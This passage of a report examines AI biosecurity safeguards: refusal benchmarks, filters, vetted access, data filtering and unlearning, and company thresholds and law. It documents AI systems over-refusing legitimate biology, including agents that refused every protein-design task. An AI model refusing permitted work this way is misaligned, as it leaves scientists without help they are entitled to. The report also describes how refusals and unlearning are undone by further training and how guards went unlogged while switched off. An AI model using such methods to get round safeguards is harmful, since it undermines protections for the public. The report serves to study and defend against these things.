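A model that refuses everything has a perfect score on dangerous requests but is useless, so refusal rates alone are not enough to compare models. Weidener and colleagues therefore used Youden's *J*, the share of risky prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of risky prompts and 90% of harmless ones has a *J* of 0.05, while one that refuses 80% of risky prompts and 5% of harmless ones has a *J* of 0.75. In their results, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a *J* 65% lower than that of earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dual-use prompts.

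However, *J* gives both kinds of error the same weight, even though hostile users are extremely rare. A 5% refusal rate on harmless prompts would affect a huge number of people. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench are also legitimate research tasks, and some could lead to an antidote. A high *J* usefully shows that a model responds differently to different levels of risk, but a biologist might still object to many of the refusals that produced it.

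Wintermute and colleagues found that nearly all the systems they tested refused legitimate tasks more often than tasks with a hidden hazard. Systems that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), as one would expect if the safeguards were reacting to worrying vocabulary rather than the biology. The test was designed to expose such a reaction. Many of its legitimate tasks contained worrying vocabulary and its hazardous tasks avoided it, so its percentages do not estimate how often these systems go wrong in everyday use.

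Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters, not the models. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues hope that models that reason about a request could do better than filters, and they asked the models to judge each task instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%, but GPT-5.5's own refusals of legitimate tasks rose to 20% in one set-up. The idea remains largely untested because the filters blocked so many tasks that few were left to judge.

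BioTIER, which SecureBio has used to test 52 models, takes into account that the right answer depends on who is asking. Models should refuse to answer 398 of its 542 questions when the general public asks them. Of these, 249 concern a narrow range of very dangerous knowledge that models should withhold from essentially everyone, and 149 concern dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. The remaining 144 questions are harmless, though some are close to the boundary. Beam, the model released in November, refused 64.6% of the 398 requests and ranked second of 13 models. But according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it refused 62.9% of the most dangerous requests and 67.3% of the dual-use ones, so it was slightly stricter about material that some scientists should receive. The report also cautions that a high refusal rate does not show how much is lost when a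 model refuses legitimate requests.

### Which safeguard did the work, and what got through

A company that builds a biology assistant on top of someone else's model may add its own filter and then credit it for every refusal. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separated the two. If the provider refuses a share *P* of legitimate requests, and the added filter intervenes on a share *D* of those that remain, the total share affected is

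*P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*.

The total rate of interference with legitimate questions can never be lower than the provider's own refusal rate, *P*. On one set of legitimate biology questions, the providers' refusal rates were 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with zero for Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. An added filter that intervened on a tenth of the remaining questions would raise the total for Opus 4.8 to about 40%. No adjustment to that filter could reduce the total to 20%, the limit Mahato set for interference with legitimate work.

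In a later test with different questions, two of six combinations of model and filter met the 20% limit for harmless requests while still intervening more often on risky ones. Both used the same Claude model, whose refusal rate without a filter was already 55.3 percentage points higher for risky requests than for harmless ones. One filter reduced this difference by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. Counting only the final refusals would have made the filters look effective. When Mahato tried the two combinations on 104 new pairs of questions, they still distinguished risky from harmless requests, but Mahato could not confirm that they met the limit.

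Counting refusals also leaves out what the other answers contain. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models sometimes answered dual-use prompts with a warning followed by partial help. Mahato tried to use AI models as graders to check whether edited answers had lost their sensitive content, but none of the graders passed the reliability checks set in advance. Mahato therefore does not claim that any of these safeguards reduces biological risk. The three benchmarks do not show this either, because testing it would require an uplift trial in which one group used the safeguarded model and another used the same model without its safeguards.

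### The cost to legitimate biology

Scientists' main complaint is that the safeguards obstruct the people who could do the most good with the models. Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic knew that its launch settings for Fable 5 would frustrate biologists, and after the August revision it described the model as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

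Dangerous and valuable work can be nearly identical. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A guard that reliably blocked all the information an attacker might want would therefore also block some medical research, however well its developer had trained it.

Refusals disrupt work more when an agent is doing it, because an automated process may stop where a person could ask a colleague. If each step of a 20-step analysis had a 5% chance of refusal, the agent would finish only 36% of the time. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three of six leading models, running as agents with protein-design tools, refused every task.

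Anthropic's low reported refusal rates are compatible with these complaints. The 0.05% in the January paper is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. If professional biology made up 0.1% of traffic and accounted for all the blocked requests, the guard would block half of the biologists' requests. To show how its safeguards affect scientists, a company would have to publish the refusal rate for scientists.

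There is less evidence about how much research the refusals prevent or delay. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, as saying that interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Those users were not necessarily biologists, and some of the interventions concerned cybersecurity. The benchmarks count refusals, not abandoned projects, and a scientist whose request is refused may use an older model or do the work in the usual way. The loss to research is real, but nobody has measured it in a way that allows comparison with a reduction in risk.

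### Vetted access

Developers reply that they can verify who scientists are and then give them what they withhold from the public. Vetting lowers *p* in the inequality, the hostile share of the people asking, so answering becomes the better policy for requests that a public service should refuse. It also reduces the drawbacks of strict settings for everyone else, because fewer legitimate experts remain in the public group.

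Anthropic and OpenAI each have several schemes that give selected users special access to their models. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that this model, the company's newest, is available to vetted organisations through verification programmes. Projects funded by Anthropic's grants for rare disease research may also qualify for exemptions from the biology safeguards. OpenAI's special access programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, which considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI has also given selected government partners in the United States and allied countries access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, for public health and biodefence work.

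These schemes still seem small compared with the number of people the safeguards affect. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists could use only its Opus-class models. It was setting up a separate programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and said only that it had enrolled the first participants. It released Mythos 5.1 in September and limited access to "a small set of vetted organizations".

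The argument depends heavily on how many scientists the scheme enrols. Suppose that professional scientists send 60,000 of the 200,000 harmless requests that the strict setting blocks each day. If they all ask equally often, a scheme that enrols one scientist in 20 would restore about 3,000 of those requests and leave the other 57,000 blocked.

Vetting by institution also favours scientists who already have advantages. To qualify for Anthropic's subscriptions, a scientist must lead a research group at an academic or non-profit institution, though other group members can then join. Similar rules for the more powerful models would exclude independent researchers and small companies, and universities in poorer countries may find it harder to document their security controls. The developer's own staff do not face these obstacles. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results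 that the company obtained partly with Mythos models, while it was blocking life-science research in its most capable model and before it had launched an access programme for scientists.

Vetting also lets in some people who would misuse the model. It would probably exclude most lone novices, who have no institution to vouch for them, but not a trained scientist in a state weapons programme. An honest scientist may also share an account or lose control of it. Misuse of a vetted account is more dangerous than misuse of an ordinary one, because the developer has relaxed the safeguards on it.

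*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes three tiers of access to protein-design tools, drawing on the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Research institutions would vouch for their members, and developers would continue to monitor what vetted users did and what the tools produced. There would be penalties for misuse and for institutions that supervised their members carelessly. The penalties are probably the most useful part, since an institution that risks nothing has little reason to refuse a colleague's request. But they might also make cautious universities reluctant to vouch for anyone whose work looks sensitive, including the virologists who most need access.

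NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has developed similar plans for managed access to specialised biological models. It wants to limit the most powerful ones to responsible researchers and make the safeguards hard for users to remove.

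## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model itself

A developer that runs its model as a service can quickly block an answer, close an account or tighten a filter. It loses these options when it releases an open-weight model. A classifier guard is a separate program, so people who download the model don't have to run it. Refusal training changes the model itself, but further training can reverse it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that many open models already have public versions with the refusals removed.

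The main alternative is to release a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. A developer can leave hazardous documents out of the training text (data filtering) or train on everything and then try to remove the knowledge (unlearning).

### Removing knowledge after training

Much of the work on unlearning uses a test and a method from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test's multiple-choice questions cover fairly harmless knowledge related to hazardous knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

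The method, known as RMU, works on the internal values that a model computes as it reads. Developers train the finished model a little further to minimise

‖h(hazardous text) − r‖² + α × ‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖².

Here h stands for the altered model's internal values, h₀ for the original model's, and r for a fixed random pattern. The first term pushes the model towards treating hazardous text as noise. The second keeps its handling of ordinary text close to the original model's, and α sets the balance between them.

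In later tests, the removal did not last. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid the existing methods. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared RMU directly with filtering. In the largest models tested, undoing RMU took about a thirteenth of the training text needed to undo the most durable form of filtering, even though the RMU model had at first seemed much more ignorant. How little a model appears to know just after unlearning is therefore a poor guide to how much further training would restore the knowledge.

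The usual explanation is that unlearning changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of it in place. Researchers still test new unlearning methods on WMDP, which *Distinguishable Deletion* describes as measuring accuracy on hazardous questions and on a set of ordinary ones. A method could lower accuracy on the hazardous questions, preserve it on the ordinary ones, and still be easy to undo.

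### Leaving documents out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents contained too few to need further review. A trained classifier then assessed the rest. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

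The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used selected text. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 5.0%, so the classifier kept nearly half of the documents the word list had caught in that phase.

The effect of filtering was hard to measure because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options side by side. In the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

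The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that this is not very much in absolute terms, and it is less than a thousandth of the original training text. They thought that assembling suitable text might be a bigger obstacle to such training than computing power. They tried adding false information about the subject to the training text, but this did not help and often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions.

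Anthropic published a smaller result the same month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model with expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not report what share of the text they removed, and they left for later work the question of whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

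A classifier's accuracy on test documents can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. In one study, the classifier that did best on invented test documents made the filter worse when it was added as a second check on real documents. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter.

### Larger models

Three studies from 2026 each trained models of increasing size to see whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. One is Rathi and Radford's. The other two are *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues) and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues).

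| Study | Largest model | What the researchers removed | Effect as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medical text, as a harmless stand-in | Stronger |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology and other dual-use text | Stronger |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Virus data, from specialised biological models | Stronger |

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because hazardous passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computing power.

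The studies agree less about how well filtering withstands further training. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, restoring the knowledge took a smaller share of the original training effort, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger share. Maiwald and colleagues still concluded that further training could restore the lost ability with modest computing, even in their largest model. This matters because developers typically release specialised biological models with open weights and have preferred filtering as a safeguard.

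These models are all smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' models, and leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger. The best evidence from a bigger model is discouraging. OpenAI removed hazardous biological text from the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters, and roughly halved several other collections of biological text. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved those collections.

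This does not contradict the smaller studies, because halving the text about a subject has a much smaller effect than removing all of it. Suppose a model's error rate on a subject is proportional to the amount of text about it raised to the power −0.1. Halving the text would raise the error rate by only 7%. To double the error rate, a developer would have to remove 99.9% of the text. The exponent is invented, but if real models learn in roughly this way, a filter has to be very thorough to have much effect.

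### Knowledge that a developer can detach

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. A developer that wanted a version for vetted virologists and another for everyone else would have to train two models, which is extremely expensive at the largest sizes. Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the company AE Studio, developed a cheaper method with Anthropic. They add a small module to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject, so that a layer's output is

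h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + …

E₁ is the general part of the layer, and the other E terms are the modules. Each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if the developer removes it. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it and the general part learns only some of the time, so most of the virology knowledge collects in the module. The developer could then delete the module before releasing the weights and keep the full version for vetted users.

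In an 800-million-parameter model with four such subjects, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, both initially and after a limited amount of further training. It worked far better than filtering when the researchers had labelled only part of the sensitive text, as a real developer would. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used the method in any Claude product and is not sure it ever will.

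### What a filtered model can still do

Critics object that a model may infer what its developer left out, and there is some evidence for this. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from the few French phrases scattered through its English training documents. Roland and colleagues set aside four topics from a collection of children's stories and trained each filtered model on the remaining stories plus at most one of the four. One of these models predicted stories on a topic excluded from its training as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training, though stories have a lot in common whatever their topic.

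Maiwald and colleagues found less of this in biology. Models trained without data on some groups of viruses did not readily compensate with what they had learned about others. But all these experiments measured recall or prediction in fairly small models, and none tested whether a model that reasons well could work out the missing information. The objection is probably strongest for novel threats, because no document describes them and a filter can remove only the background knowledge.

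Users can also supply the missing documents themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models answered well. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried. They argue that someone who can already find the right document gains little from a model. The computer-based trial with novices weakly supports this, since models did not help on the one long task for which everyone already had the most relevant paper. This argument does not apply to a user who has the document but cannot understand it, or to a model that can search the web and find the document unaided.

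The same weakness can be useful when a company controls the service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could run a filtered model for everyone and give trusted users access to a separate library of sensitive documents.

### What honest users lose

The studies report little damage to ordinary knowledge, but their tests mostly covered subjects not closely related to the material removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on school and college biology but left out the virology and medical genetics questions, because these overlapped too much with the hazardous ones. This is a sensible way to check for unintended damage, but it means that "no measurable loss" does not cover virology, where honest scientists would be most likely to notice one. Chen and colleagues found that chemistry and biology suffered first when they made their filter stricter, and Rathi and Radford saw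 a slight loss in biology when they removed medicine.

*Position* (2026), whose subtitle says alignment researchers are unintentionally building "a Censor's Toolkit", warns that filtering could be used for political censorship. Because filtering works on any subject, a government could remove a massacre from a model's knowledge of history as easily as a company removes virology. Someone who manipulates public text could also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing.

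Developers' secrecy makes this objection harder to answer. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of O'Brien and colleagues' study by EleutherAI, the non-profit that helped run it, reports that some developers said in 2025 that they filtered their data for safety, but none described their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, called the companies "incredibly secretive" and attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. A developer could publish the subjects it filters and the share of text it removes without revealing anything hazardous.

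### Restricting the data

If further training can restore what a filter removed, the protection depends on whether an attacker can get the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the most sensitive data before any developer can train on it. It sorts biological data into five levels by how much each kind might contribute to dangerous abilities in a model. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. At the highest levels, approved scientists would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing system, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England and the United States already use patient records in this way.

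An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The restrictions would be lifted for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, and that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web.

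The proposal's main limitation is that it covers only new data, and Maiwald and colleagues say that most of the data relevant to models like theirs is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels assume a model needs sensitive data to gain a sensitive ability. If models can learn the same things from large amounts of ordinary data, the levels will need revising. The plan would also need every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules. It seems most useful for stopping the problem from growing.

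### Testing for the worst case

Testing an open-weight model only as released can badly understate the danger, because others can alter it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained one version to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity. They compared both versions with OpenAI's o3 and other open-weight models.

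The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests and about as well on SecureBio's. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. The altered version was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

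The method is much more informative than counting refusals. If anything, the comparison made gpt-oss look worse than it should, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training. But the comparison relied on marginal risk, which has a well-known flaw. If every new open model is acceptable because it is only 5% more capable than the last, capability doubles after about 15 releases, even though no developer's decision looked dangerous. The result also depends on the training methods of 2025, and people can later apply better ones to the same weights.

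There is less public information about the biological abilities of newer open models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) describes as the largest open-weight model to date. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testing bodies, assessed it jointly, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers cyberattacks and does not measure its biological abilities. The agencies found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

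### Whether to release the weights

Supporters of open release say that it lets outsiders inspect, repair and build on a model without a company's permission, and that it keeps control of AI from concentrating in a few firms. Good evidence supports the first claim. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study safeguards, and outsiders need the weights to test how durable a safeguard is. Open models could also help the biologists whom vetting schemes leave out, though a thorough filter would remove some of the knowledge they need.

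The main arguments against release are that nobody can undo it and that open models follow closed ones quickly; recorded harm matters less to the case. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the gap at six to twelve months. If that held for biology, an open model as capable as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic put under stronger safeguards in May 2025, would have appeared by about May 2026.

The short gap also weakens the case for holding back any single model, because a developer that refuses to release its weights may delay the spread of the same ability by only a few months. The delay is more useful if others use it to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic genetic material. The short gap also leaves little time for the best available test, a laboratory trial like Active Site's. About eight months passed between the start of that trial and the publication of its results, so a developer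 that waited for a similar trial before an open release might find that someone else had already released a comparable model.

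## How the evidence is used in company rules and law

Developers rarely have conclusive evidence about a model's biological risk when they decide whether to release it. The largest developers have therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all include thresholds for biological weapons. The companies wrote these rules themselves, and newer laws make some of them enforceable.

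### Where three companies draw the line

The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 version, OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's April 2026 version. OpenAI's is the oldest, but in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Threshold | Who the model would help | Threat | Evidence that triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Known | The company's judgement, from tests, trials and comparison with earlier models | Classifier guards, vetting for exemptions, jailbreak testing, protection against theft of the model |
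| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist | Novel, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | The company's judgement, mostly from expert panels and trials | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Evaluations showing meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls |
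| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model could do all the work itself | Mainly novel | Evaluations showing that the model has this ability | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | People with low to medium resources, in the wording of September 2025 | Known and novel together, in the same wording | Early-warning tests and expert assessment | A safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and security for the model's weights |

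For known threats, Anthropic and OpenAI consider almost the same kind of person, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic refers to help well beyond what is currently on the public internet. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 14% with today's free tools and 15% with a new model. The new model's uplift would be ten percentage points against OpenAI's baseline and one point against today's tools. A fixed baseline prevents a model from looking safer just because other AI tools have improved, but it is harder to test against because researchers cannot give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021.

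None of the companies sets a number for how much help is too much. AI Lab Watch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that would be either 100 people or all one million. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is just as open to interpretation.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels for significant but less than critical risks, including biological ones. These levels resemble the intermediate warning levels that critics have proposed for Anthropic. Frontier Risk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but thought the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

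OpenAI's written policy for a Critical model is the strictest, because the company would have to stop developing it. This gives OpenAI a strong commercial reason to conclude that a model is not Critical. Anthropic would lose less by finding that a model had crossed its threshold for novel threats, since it could extend its existing protections and continue.

In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) changed that threshold from models that give attackers significant help to models that can replace one of a few hundred leading specialists. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the change was a weakening, because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and assumes that scarce expertise is the only obstacle that matters.

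The change seems to have affected the result of at least one assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepted in its August risk report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. They probably would have met the threshold as worded in February. That wording was arguably too broad, since a good search engine could also significantly help an expert team. But companies set thresholds in advance so that they will not be tempted to change them when a model gets close, and Anthropic changed this one a month after conceding that many models met its literal wording.

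### The precaution of 2025 and what became of it

In 2025 Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 added classifier guards and stronger protection against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic applied Level 3 as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for known threats, but it could no longer rule this out. The result of its planning trial had also come close to the company's limit.

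The reasoning is that leaving out needed safeguards is a worse mistake than adding unneeded ones. If Opus 4 was harmless, the safeguards wasted some computing power and blocked some legitimate science, but Anthropic could remove them later. If it was dangerous, Anthropic could never take back the information an unprotected version had given people. For example, if the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, they are worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. With figures like these, even weak evidence of danger justifies the safeguards, and a developer would need good evidence that the model is safe before leaving them off.

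The precaution did not cover theft by sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic had removed that threat from its Level 3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July, when it treated its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Anthropic then extended Level 3 to every model at least as capable as Opus 4. By February 2026 this included Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 still had lighter safeguards. In September Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the threshold for known threats. By October it was treating Haiku 5.5, its latest small model, the same way, based on automated tests alone.

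Anthropic has not shown that any of these models would enable a novice to make a weapon. It put Opus 5.5 in the same category as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as having this ability, because Opus 5.5 was broadly as capable. When discussing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. The classification of Opus 5.5 therefore depends on a series of comparisons going back to Opus 4, whose own status was uncertain.

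Active Site's laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, suggests that the model may not have crossed the threshold. But later models are considerably more capable, so the precaution is easier to defend for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 4.

Anthropic judged Opus 5.5, like Mythos 5.1 before it, to be below the threshold for novel threats, but still gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards that also restrict dual-use research. Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic rated well below Opus 5.5 on novel threats, received only the narrower set. In practice, Anthropic already increases its safeguards against novel threats in steps, although its written policy has a single threshold.

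### Marginal and absolute risk

The February 2026 report rates the risk from known threats as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic considered both ratings accurate for the marginal risk its own models add and for absolute risk, which is the industry-wide total if every developer had similar models and practices.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose ten companies each offer a model that would raise the annual chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and an attacker needs only one of them. If any one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, even though the ten models together add a full percentage point.

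Anthropic's measure of absolute risk prevents this, but it does not show the actual danger, which a government would want to know. If Anthropic guards its models well and a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, both of Anthropic's figures may be low while the actual danger is high.

Both ratings also relied on the assumption that Anthropic's safeguards were working. According to The Next Web, the company disclosed in its August report that its classifier guards had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Nobody noticed because the setting that switched off the guards had also switched off the logging.

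Anthropic then had a model search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but saw a greater chance than before that it had missed similar problems elsewhere. It changed its February rating from very low to low. Testing a model's abilities would not have found this fault, which is a good reason for outsiders to check the safeguards as well as the models.

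Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the Level 3 protections for chemical and biological weapons among the commitments Anthropic still makes regardless of its competitors, so the change has not removed the safeguards against known threats.

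The other two companies also take rivals' models into account. Google DeepMind's framework says the marginal risk of releasing a model "is likely low" if other available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it has promised to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

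Critics object that relying on marginal risk lets every developer justify a release by pointing to the others. One company's refusal to release a model may change little if people can get the same help elsewhere, but its rivals can make the same argument, and the least careful company then sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic tries to make the argument harder to use. If it believes the industry-wide risk is high and relies on marginal risk to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, must also approve the decision. Anthropic can still use the argument under these rules, but it has to do so openly. A rule that binds every developer would prevent this, because no company could then cite a less careful competitor as its reason for going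 ahead.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must consider whether a model could significantly lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or significantly increase their impact. They must define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable, then send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Companies that do not sign must meet the Act's requirements another way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine these developers from August 2026.

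California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, including incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. But developers choose their own thresholds, so a company that makes weaker commitments is less likely to be penalized.

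SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which is a version of the defence that everything a model produces is already on the internet. The exclusion plainly covers a model that repeats a textbook. It is much less clear whether it covers a model that combines facts from many separate sources, since no single source has them in that form. Bostrom's point about attention hazards suggests that it should not, because an attacker can gain a good deal from having someone else select the important facts.

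New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December follows California's approach more closely, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

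US federal policy on AI models has relied mainly on guidance and voluntary testing. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology advised developers, in draft guidance, on assessing chemical and biological misuse. The government's testing body evaluates models by agreement with their developers. In September 2026, leading companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House.

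The companies keep their legal documents partly separate from their own policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate document. A company may therefore be able to weaken a voluntary promise without breaking the law, if the promise is not in the framework it published to comply.

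### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

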